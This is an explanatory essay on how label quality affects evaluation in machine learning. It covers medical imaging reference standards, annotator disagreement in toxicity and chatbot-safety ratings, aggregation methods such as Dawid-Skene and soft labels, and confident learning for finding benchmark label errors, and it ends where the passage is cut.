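Labels are often taken from report text because hospitals already have it. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from reports with labels from images for 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge hospitals. Two radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The same two radiologists also labelled the reports without seeing the images. Of 165 images labelled positive for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), 123 had reports that were not labelled positive.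 For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces, 93 of the 148 reports labelled positive had images that were not labelled positive.

Neither set of labels is simply wrong. A doctor writing a report knows the patient's history and can use it to choose between explanations for the same shadow. But the choice of labels affects which software scores best. Among one family of models that learn from images and text together, the rankings for atelectasis under the two sets of labels were only weakly correlated (0.21).

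### Cohen's kappa

Researchers often defend their labels by showing that the readers agreed. Two readers who rarely mark anything will agree on most images by chance, so the usual measure, Cohen's kappa, subtracts chance agreement. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Suppose two readers check 100 scans for disease. Both mark the same 15 as diseased, each marks five more that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 75. They agree on 90% of scans. Each marked 20 scans, so if they had chosen them at random, we would expect both to mark 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of scans and neither to mark 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

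Kappa also depends on how common the disease is. If the readers agreed on 5 diseased scans and 85 healthy ones, with the same ten disagreements, they would still agree on 90% of the scans, but kappa would be 0.44. For diseases with several grades, researchers often use weighted kappa. With quadratic weights, a disagreement of two grades counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

The formula for kappa doesn't use any information about who is ill. If biopsies found cancer in 10 of the 75 scans that both readers passed as healthy, kappa would stay at 0.69. In the chest X-ray study, the two radiologists who labelled reports for consolidation agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.94, the highest for any finding that Fytas and colleagues compared, but their labels matched the image labels with a kappa of only about 0.22. Two people reading the same sentence will usually agree on what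 it means, whether or not it describes what is visible in the image.

### Voting and discussion in diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause loss of sight. Doctors grade this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, on a five-step scale from photographs of the back of the eye. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared ways of deciding the grade. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs independently, then discussed each one they disagreed on until they reached consensus.

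The discussion changed the majority's grade for 113 images, raising it for 97. By the final consensus, 210 images showed moderate or worse disease. Each specialist working alone had found 74% to 82% of these, and their majority vote had found 88%, missing 25. Three general ophthalmologists did about as well individually, at 75% to 76%, but their majority vote reached only 84%. Most differences between the majority vote and the consensus involved small details, such as a missed microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a vessel) or dust on the lens that looked like one.

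Kappa was 0.90, so it would have been little help in detecting the 25 missed cases. The specialists' vote and the consensus agreed on whether disease was moderate or worse for 98.1% of images, compared with 80.2% expected by chance.

The better labels also changed the engineers' estimate of how much sharper images helped their software. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. With sharper images, the AUC for detecting any retinopathy rose by about 0.01 when judged against the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when judged against the consensus. If they had used only the majority vote, they might have concluded that sharper images were hardly worth using. They needed consensus grades on only 3,737 images to tune the software, equal to 0.22% of the training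 set.

One weakness is that the same three specialists supplied both the votes and the consensus. They also refined the boundaries between grades during their discussions, so another panel might have set them differently. If all three missed something at first, they had no disagreement to discuss.

Later work suggests that the choice of panel can matter a good deal. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI assistant. Scored against the images' public labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the assistant to 65.3% with it. A new panel of one radiologist and two trainees then judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The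 assistant had been trained on labels from the same public collection, so if a student copied an error it had learned from them, the public labels could count that answer as correct.

The new panel may also be wrong. Before discussion, its members had a kappa of only 0.18 on the full grading scale, and images with identical initial ratings sometimes received different final grades. Baltay and colleagues call their standard a competing reference and do not claim that it is better.

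Some teams deliberately avoid discussion. For *Ran Score* (2026), six radiologists labelled X-ray reports, and a finding needed four votes. The team used no adjudicator because it wanted to preserve the normal variation between doctors. This is reasonable for measuring what most doctors would conclude, but the results from diabetic eye disease favour discussion when the question is whether the patient is ill.

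### Biopsies and skin tone

Discussion cannot settle a diagnosis that the photograph does not show. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, therefore built a test from 656 photographs of skin lesions that Stanford clinics had biopsied between 2010 and 2020. They matched patients with dark and light skin by diagnosis, age, sex and date of photograph where they could. They then tested three well-known systems for telling cancers from harmless lesions. The table gives the AUC, where 0.50 is no better than guessing.

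| System | Earlier tests | All biopsied lesions | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

At their usual thresholds, ModelDerm detected 41% of the cancers on light skin and 12% on dark skin, while DeepDerm detected 69% on light skin and 23% on dark skin.

Three dermatologists also judged the photographs, which tested the kind of label many earlier systems had relied on. Their majority vote identified 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin. A test set labelled by that vote would list the other 28% and 41% as harmless, and a system that missed the same cancers would be scored as correct. The paper reports the difference between skin tones as highly significant, which is hard to reconcile with only 49 and 48 cancers in the two groups.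 The gap for common diseases, 93% against 62%, is more convincing.

Further training on the new images brought DeepDerm's AUC to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and HAM 10000's to 0.74 and 0.77. This removed the measured gap, but it does not show that skin tone caused the poor results overall. The new images also included rarer diseases. When Daneshjou and colleagues left those out, ModelDerm's AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.74 and its gap between skin tones disappeared, though the gaps in the other two systems remained.

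Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the two causes. A model trained on skin cancers scored 0.62 in balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across categories) on familiar kinds of image, but 0.21 on a collection made up mostly of rashes, infections and other conditions it had not learned. On the Stanford images, the gap between skin tones was 0.10 to 0.18 across four models, and the lowest-scoring group was not always the one with the darkest skin. Those gaps may be partly noise, because each group had only 55 to 77 test images and subtracting the worst group's score from the best group's can produce a gap by chance alone. A meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, reports an average AUC gap of 0.07. The disadvantage on dark skin therefore looks real but smaller than the 2022 figures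 suggested, and unfamiliar diseases can reduce accuracy more.

Biopsy labels are expensive, so the datasets that have them are small. Fitzpatrick17k, a widely used alternative, has about 17,000 skin images, but *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026) puts its label noise at over 30%. Biopsies are also selective labels, like the contents of searched cars, because doctors biopsy lesions that worry them. The Stanford images therefore include few obviously harmless moles and no cancers that every doctor overlooked. If doctors overlook more cancers on dark skin, even a biopsy-confirmed test will understate that disparity.

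### Cancers that appear between screenings

Follow-up can reveal cancers that nobody suspected when the image was read. In breast screening, some women are diagnosed with cancer between a clear mammogram and their next scheduled one, often because they notice a lump. Doctors call these interval cancers. Some were visible on the mammogram but missed, and others grew later.

A test set that takes its labels from screening results alone will count women with interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one, as healthy. This makes software that finds the same cancers as radiologists look more accurate than it is. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a study of stored mammograms, the AI gave its highest risk score to 92.7% of the cancers that screening had detected but only 40.0% of the interval cancers.

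Researchers can repair much of this by adding follow-up records to old images. A Danish study, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, counted a woman as healthy only if she stayed cancer-free for 24 months. But stored images cannot show what radiologists would have done with the AI's advice, and having radiologists reread them is a poor substitute. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used 758 old examinations, half of them from women with cancer. In the original screening, where cancer was far less common, radiologists had caught 61% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 2% of the healthy women. When rereading the images without AI, radiologists caught 81% and wrongly flagged 33%. With AI, they caught 75% and wrongly flagged 14%, so the AI appeared to make them miss more cancers.

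A randomised trial avoids these problems because researchers change patients' care and then count what happens. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 105,934 Swedish women had either the standard reading by two radiologists or AI-supported reading. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

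| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| True positive rate (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The trial's main aim was to show that AI support did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly met its aim. The 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline is the best estimate, but the data are also compatible with no reduction or a small increase.

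The difference in true positive rate was statistically significant, but the interval cancer rate is the better test. The true positive rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. With about 53,000 women in each group, the published rates imply roughly 340 cancers found at screening with AI and 260 without. AI screening therefore found about 80 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so many of the extra cancers must be ones that would not have appeared within the follow-up period. Finding them early may save lives, or some may be so slow-growing that they would never have caused harm. Finding either kind raises the true positive rate, but finding harmless cancers cannot reduce the number of interval cancers.

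In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez praises the trial's 44% cut in reading workload, but notes that the trial covered only one country and one AI system. The gain in true positive rate held across ages and breast densities, but the trial did not record race or ethnicity, so we can't tell from it whether the gain also held across ethnic groups.

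### Auditing outlines without clean labels

Many datasets have no biopsy, follow-up or second panel to check the labels against. For these datasets, Parikh and colleagues designed the audit that picked out the women's shrunken outlines. It adapts confident learning, a way of finding suspect labels from a model's predictions. They split the images into five parts, trained on four and predicted the fifth, so that no model was used on images it had trained on. A pixel's label is suspect if the model predicts the other label with at least the average confidence it has in that other label for pixels that carry it.

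Two measures follow for each image. The "combined area" below is every pixel that either the label or the model places inside the outline.

Suspected error rate = suspect pixels ÷ combined area
Directional rate = (suspect pixels inside the label − suspect pixels outside it) ÷ combined area

Suppose an annotator outlines 800 pixels of a mole, and the model confidently marks those and 200 more. The suspected error rate is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 20%, and the directional rate is −20%, which suggests that the outline is too small. If the label had 100 pixels too many on one side and 100 too few on the other, and the combined area were still 1,000 pixels, the error rate would still be 20% but the directional rate would be zero. Averaging both rates over each group shows which groups' labels look worse and whether they tend to look too large or too small.

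The team tested the audit on four datasets. On the faces, it gave a directional rate of −6.1% for women when half their outlines were too small and +1.1% when half were too large, so it identified the direction correctly. When all the women's outlines were too small, the rate weakened to −2.9%. On microscope images of cells, where two annotation styles differed in only about 4% of pixels, adding the looser style to one group barely changed its suspected error rate.

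The third dataset contained real outlines of skin lesions. Before the researchers altered anything, the suspected error rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin, and the outlines for darker skin tended to look too small. The annotators may have drawn those outlines badly, or the model may be less accurate on darker skin. The audit cannot distinguish the two without some verified outlines. The fourth dataset, also of skin lesions, had the same limitation.

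Parikh and colleagues also tried to correct the bias. Their model learns each group's outlining style separately, then draws every outline in the style of the group with the better labels. When half of the women's outlines were shrunken, this method cut the true gap between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.5, while standard fairness constraints left it at 5.6 or more. When all of the women's outlines were shrunken, it cut the gap from 21.0 to 8.9. Someone has to decide which group has the better labels, and if both groups' labels are bad, the model will reproduce one group's mistakes for everyone.

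Skin redness shows how such an audit can mislead. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) examined SkinCon, a dataset in which annotators recorded visible signs of disease in photographs. Among patients with the same disease, the odds that an annotator had marked redness were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. Redness is harder to see on dark skin and may look violet, so many of the missing marks are probably oversights. A model trained on these labels reproduced most of the difference on new images, although it was not given the patients' skin type. Its odds of marking redness were 0.25 times as high on dark skin as on light skin.

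The researchers then looked for images whose dermatologist-checked captions mentioned redness although SkinCon recorded none. Three methods of finding label errors had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65 on this task. A baseline that used only how often each disease causes redness, not the photograph, reached 0.72. Confident learning also flagged existing redness labels about three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin. Deleting the flagged labels would have made the imbalance worse.

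The captions are also an imperfect standard, because the dermatologists saw the same photographs and may have missed the same signs. Li and colleagues recommend that annotation guidelines describe how redness looks on dark skin, and that independent reviewers check the suspected errors.

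## Offensive posts on which annotators disagree

Whether a post is offensive or a chatbot's reply is unsafe depends partly on how people take it, so no test can show that a panel of annotators was wrong in the way a biopsy can show that dermatologists were wrong about a mole. Developers therefore use people's judgements as the ground truth, typically a majority vote of three to five annotators. Majority voting works well when the outvoted annotators made a mistake, but it discards what they knew when they understood the post differently or better.

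### Dialect and toxicity labels

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans and some other people. Its speakers casually use some words that other people hear as insults. Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company Alphabet, gave a toxicity score of 6% to "I saw him yesterday" and 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in AAE.

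Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for the cause in the labels. They took two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train such detectors, and estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be AAE. The estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the other. They then trained a classifier on each. The one trained on the first collection, of about 25,000 tweets, gave these results:

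| | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| False positive rate for "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |

The classifier's higher accuracy on AAE tweets is weak evidence that it works better for AAE. The two AAE figures together imply that at least 87% of these tweets were labeled "offensive", so a classifier could match most of the labels by flagging nearly every tweet. The true false positive rate may also be higher than 46.3%, because a wrong flag can count as correct when the label has the same error, as in the infection example.

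On a separate collection of tweets, the classifiers labelled AAE tweets offensive or abusive about twice as often as tweets in White-aligned English. This is evidence of bias only if AAE tweets are not more offensive on average, as Sap and colleagues assume. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same pattern with classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

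Sap and colleagues also tested whether extra information would change annotators' judgments. They collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets under each of three conditions, with different workers in each. Workers who saw only the text said that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings. The figure was 33.1% among workers who were told the likely dialect and 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. Some of the original labels therefore look like misunderstandings that better instructions would prevent, although some workers may have wanted not to seem prejudiced. Workers who saw only the text were also less likely to say that an AAE tweet offended them personally (26.9% of ratings) than that it could offend someone.

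### Annotators' beliefs

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied which people give which ratings. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. In another, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post.

Beliefs mattered most for anti-Black posts. In the first study, the higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found these posts (correlation −0.57). People who thought hate speech harmful found them more racist (0.53). The associations were much weaker for posts in African American English (AAE). In the first study, racist beliefs had a correlation of 0.09 with racism ratings for these posts. In the second, conservative annotators rated them as somewhat more offensive than liberal annotators did.

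The researchers expected White annotators to rate AAE posts as more toxic than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference. Recruiting more Black annotators may therefore do less to correct these labels than telling all annotators about the dialect. In what they call a pilot, the researchers also compared Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts with annotators' ratings of how racist the posts were. The scores correlated more strongly with ratings from annotators high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with ratings from those low in them (0.17), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

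### DICES, with about 100 ratings per conversation

Six ratings per post are too few to tell a group's view from the opinions of the individuals asked. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more ratings per item. They used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, and asked raters whether the last reply was harmful, biased, misleading or otherwise against policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any of these questions, the rating counted as unsafe.

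| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters recruited | 173, in India and the US | 123, in the US |
| Raters removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 104 after removals |

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the smaller set. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answered that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, including 16 of the 23 Black raters and 9 of the 25 White raters. A panel of White raters would probably have passed it.

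That example is more clear-cut than the data as a whole. When Homan and colleagues modelled the ratings of all 1,340 conversations, they found no clear difference by race alone after holding the raters' other characteristics constant. Combinations of race and gender mattered more. The odds that East Asian women rated a conversation unsafe were about half those for White men, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to see a problem.

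DICES-350 also includes a safety expert's label for every conversation. The expert disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations, and in most of those cases the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe. Choosing one set of labels over the other could therefore change a chatbot's measured safety more than many improvements to the chatbot would.

### Majority vote, Dawid-Skene and soft labels

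Majority vote gives every annotator equal weight, even if some are more careful than others, and it treats a six-to-four split the same as a unanimous answer.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a method that does. They were working on patient records, where several doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. The method assumes that each item has one true answer, and estimates the answers and the annotators' error rates together. For offensive posts, it goes like this:

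1. Give each post a provisional probability of being offensive, such as the share of annotators who said so.
2. Using those probabilities, estimate the base rate of offensive posts. For each annotator, also estimate how often they flag offensive posts and how often they flag harmless ones.
3. Recalculate each post's probability. For each possible true answer, multiply its base rate by the chance that each annotator would have responded as they did, then scale the results to add up to 100%.
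4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* gives an example in which step 3 overturns a majority vote. To put it in terms of posts, suppose 20% of posts are offensive. Anna flags 75% of offensive posts and 40% of harmless ones, Ben flags 65% and 30%, and Carla flags 90% and 20%. Anna and Ben flag a particular post, but Carla does not.

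Offensive: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
Harmless: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the post is offensive is 0.00975 ÷ (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three annotators flagged it. An annotator who flags 90% of posts regardless of content has no effect on this probability, because their label multiplies both terms by the same number.

The multiplication is valid only if annotators' errors are independent given the true answer, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model's key assumption. This assumption fails when annotators share a misunderstanding.

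Other methods preserve the disagreement rather than settle on a single answer. A soft label keeps the distribution of ratings, so if six of ten annotators call a post offensive, the target is 60%. Annotator modelling instead predicts each annotator's rating and counts how often the prediction is wrong.

### One classifier, ten raters

Suppose ten people, four of whom speak a certain dialect, rate 100 posts. All ten call 40 of the posts offensive and another 40 harmless. The remaining 20 are in the dialect, and the four speakers call each of these harmless while the other six raters call it offensive. A classifier labels the first 80 posts as the raters did, with full confidence. It gives each of the 20 disputed posts a 90% probability of being offensive, so it flags them.

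Dawid-Skene starts by giving each disputed post a 60% probability of being offensive. Step 2 then estimates that the outsiders flag all offensive posts and 17% of harmless ones, while the dialect speakers miss 23% of offensive posts and never flag a harmless one. With a base rate of 52%, step 3 compares 0.52 × 0.23⁴ with 0.48 × 0.17⁶, and the probability rises to 99%. After more rounds it is practically 100%, and the model estimates that the dialect speakers miss a third of all offensive posts. This happens because the model treats the six outsiders' labels as independent evidence, even though the outsiders share the same outlook.

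For soft labels, the score below is the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. It ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible). On a disputed post, it is |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6.

| Method | Target for a disputed post | Classifier's score on all 100 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Offensive | 100% accuracy |
| Dawid-Skene | Offensive, almost certainly | 100% accuracy |
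| Soft label | 60% offensive | Average distance 0.12 |
| Each annotator's view | Six "offensive", four "harmless" | 8% error: 0% for outsiders, 20% for speakers |

If the panel instead has four outsiders and six dialect speakers, majority vote and Dawid-Skene both switch to "harmless" for the 20 disputed posts, and the same classifier's accuracy falls to 80%. Its average distance from the soft labels rises to 0.20, so the soft labels also depend on whom the developer recruited. Only the separate error rates for outsiders and speakers stay the same. These rates show which group disagrees with the classifier, but not whether the 20 posts should be removed.

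### Error or difference of view

People who see disagreement mainly as error can point to inconsistent labels. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) cites findings that some retweets of the same tweet have different labels in the larger of the two tweet collections that Sap and colleagues examined in 2019. This suggests error, though different workers may have seen the two copies. DICES provides firmer evidence, since 19 of the 123 raters in its smaller set worked suspiciously fast, gave every conversation the same rating or otherwise did poor work. The dialect experiment also supports this view, because a line of extra information changed many ratings. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports earlier work that found similar biases in experts and crowd workers and argued for better training.

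Disagreement between annotators seems to have causes besides carelessness. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which disagreement persisted as more ratings were collected, whereas disagreement due only to carelessness should fade. The annotators' task was natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of preference ratings, the kind used to train chatbots, which attributed fewer than 25% of disagreements to pure error.

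*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for hate speech. It uses HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts in which three annotators labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. Annotators disagreed on nearly half of the posts. Where they split between "hateful" and "offensive", 73% of the pairs who chose different labels had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. These annotators had evidently read the post but drew the line between the two labels in different places. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge, however, that with three annotators per post, a two-to-one split could still come from one person's misreading.

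They also trained three models on this dataset:

| Training target | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| Soft label | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| Each annotator's view | 83% | 55% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method can repair such labels afterwards. The accuracy figures are weak support for this because they measure each model's agreement with the majority label, which is itself in doubt on disputed posts. The more informative last column shows that the model trained on majority labels assigned much higher confidence to its wrong answers, which makes it harder for a moderation team to know which posts to send to a person.

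A shared task, in which teams compete on the same data, gives another kind of evidence that annotators' disagreement is not random. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes one that drew fifteen teams and used four datasets, covering irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference. The overall winner gave a language model examples of each annotator's past ratings. This helped a great deal, which it could not have done if disagreement were random. Adding demographic details made almost no difference to the winner's results, but another team, using a smaller model, did gain from including annotators' nationality and ethnicity.

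This worked better on some datasets than on others. On the inference dataset, which had only four annotators, the best system mispredicted 12% of individual answers, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common one. That system also had access to the explanations that annotators had written. On the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators, the best system mispredicted 29%, compared with 32% for guessing the most common answer, and no other team did significantly better than that guess. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results do not show that a system could predict the answers of someone new. Accurate predictions also do not show that an annotator's views are reasonable, since an annotator who lazily answers "no" every time is easy to predict.

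Asking the same person again is a better way to tell a mistake from a real difference of opinion. If one annotator twice calls "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another twice says it is not, they have different standards. If someone changes their answer, at least one of the two answers was probably a slip or a guess. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) builds a statistical model around this idea, separating ambiguous items, annotators' lasting habits, momentary lapses and real differences of interpretation. The paper applies the model to the same inference dataset, whose four annotators had reviewed all the answers, including their own, two months later without knowing who had given them. The estimates imply that a typical annotator disagreed with the consensus about 18% of the time but later rejected only about 7% of their own answers. Much of the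 disagreement therefore came from answers that the annotators did not consider mistakes. Checking whether the same holds for offensive posts would require a similar second round, which few toxicity datasets have.

Better guidelines can remove annotators' mistakes, but someone still has to decide whose standard applies to the remaining disagreements. Muhumuza and colleagues propose replacing the distinction between hateful and offensive posts with a graded scale of harm, and recruiting annotators from the communities that the posts target. They warn that these annotators would have to read abuse aimed at themselves, and say the work should therefore be voluntary and properly paid, with mental-health support.

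## Wrong answers in standard benchmarks

The answer key of a benchmark, meaning its full set of labels, can contain mistakes even on tasks where people seldom disagree about the right answer, such as doing arithmetic or telling a fox from a dog in a photograph. Someone may have mistyped a number, confused two animals or written a question that has no answer. These mistakes mattered little while models failed most questions. But on many older benchmarks the best models now get more than nine in ten questions right, and mistakes in the key can be as common as mistakes by the models.

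### How a wrong key limits a score

Suppose that 50 of the labels in a benchmark of 1,000 questions are wrong. A perfect model answers every question correctly, so it disagrees with all 50 of these labels and scores 95%. For any model, with w for the share of wrong labels:

Score = (1 − w) × accuracy on correctly labelled questions + w × share of wrong labels that the model reproduces

The second term rewards a model for making the same mistakes as the key. Two models with scores of 95% and 94% could therefore have very different true accuracies:

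| Score | True accuracy if the model reproduces none of the 50 wrong labels | True accuracy if it reproduces all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | up to 100% | 90% |
| 94% | up to 99% | 89% |

The model with the lower score could be anywhere from nine points better than the other to eleven points worse. A longer test would not show which model is better if 5% of its labels were also wrong.

A score above 95% on this benchmark would be a warning sign. To reach 98%, a model would have to reproduce at least 30 of the 50 wrong labels, which it might do if its training data included the answer key or came from people who made the same mistakes.

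When the best models have nearly equal scores, a few wrong labels can change which one ranks first. Models are now this close in word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" means the side of a river or a business that lends money. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, corrected a standard answer key and found that the leading models scored close to 95%, with no statistically significant difference between the best three model families.

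If a benchmark's creators have checked a sample of its labels, readers can estimate the score a model would get if all its answers were correct. In *BigO(Bench)*, Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025) used software to label how the running time of programs grows with the size of their input. The labels matched a human reviewer's for 84% of a sample of 125 programs, so a model that always agreed with the reviewer would match about 84% of the labels.

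### Confident learning

Checking every label by hand is expensive. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 50,000 in the part that researchers commonly use for testing. Confident learning, which the audit of skin-lesion outlines adapted, uses a model to choose the labels that people should check. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the method, which works like this:

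1. As in the audit of outlines, predict each part of the data with a model trained on the other parts. This gives every example out-of-sample probabilities, from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each class, average the probability of that class over the examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable one if there are several. Count the example in a matrix under its recorded label and this likely true label. Leave out examples that reach no threshold.
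4. Scale each row of the matrix to the number of examples with that label. The cells where the two labels differ now estimate how many errors there are of each kind.
5. Rank the examples by how far the probability of the recorded label falls below that of the best alternative, and send the worst ones to human reviewers.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 for foxes and 0.8 for dogs. If the model gives a photograph labelled "fox" a 0.85 probability of being a dog, the photograph counts as a suspected dog. Another, with 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for fox, reaches neither threshold and is left out, even though the model rates dog as more likely. The model is generally more confident about dogs than about foxes, so 0.7 is weak evidence of a dog.

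For 100 photographs labelled "fox" and 200 labelled "dog", the matrix might look like this:

| Recorded label | Counted as fox | Counted as dog | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox (100) | 60 | 15 | 80 foxes, 20 dogs |
| Dog (200) | 8 | 152 | 10 foxes, 190 dogs |

The estimate is 20 + 10 = 30 wrong labels out of 300, or 10%, so reviewers would start with the 30 worst-ranked photographs.

The method assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the true class. Annotators may confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs, but the chance of each mistake must be the same for every leopard image. Group-dependent label error breaks this assumption. The model can also be wrong, so the last step needs people. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the errors found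 by confident learning did not match well with those people recognised.

### Ten test sets in 2021

The best-known use of the method concerned models that newer ones have long replaced. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied it to ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They showed each flagged example (or, for the two largest sets, each of a sample) to five online workers, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

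The workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, but only 54 of 275 for CIFAR-10. Confirmed errors made up 3.3% of labels on average, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. The rate for ImageNet was 5.8%.

These figures leave out errors that the method missed, so experts checked 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it had not flagged and found a problem with 16% of the labels. From this, the paper estimates that close to 20% of all ImageNet labels are wrong. This estimate uses a broad definition of "wrong", because 9 of the 16 percentage points are photographs that the experts judged to fit both the recorded label and the model's alternative.

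Correcting the label errors did not change the rankings of models on the full ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets. The rankings changed greatly only when Northcutt and colleagues compared the models on the mislabelled images alone. On these images, NASNet, a large model, ranked first of 34 with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned more of the annotators' systematic mistakes.

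The researchers randomly removed correctly labelled photographs from the test to see how large the share of mislabelled ones had to be to reverse a ranking. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when that share reached about 9%, three times its actual value of 2.9%. The study is evidence that label errors could mislead someone comparing models on much messier data, but not that the rankings published at the time were wrong.

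### The platinum benchmarks

By 2025, developers had stopped reporting results on many easier benchmarks because they believed the remaining failures were mostly errors in the answer key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tested that belief on fifteen of these benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong labels and removed faulty questions, such as one that described ten cattle stalls and then divided new cows among "the twenty stalls". They called the cleaned versions platinum benchmarks.

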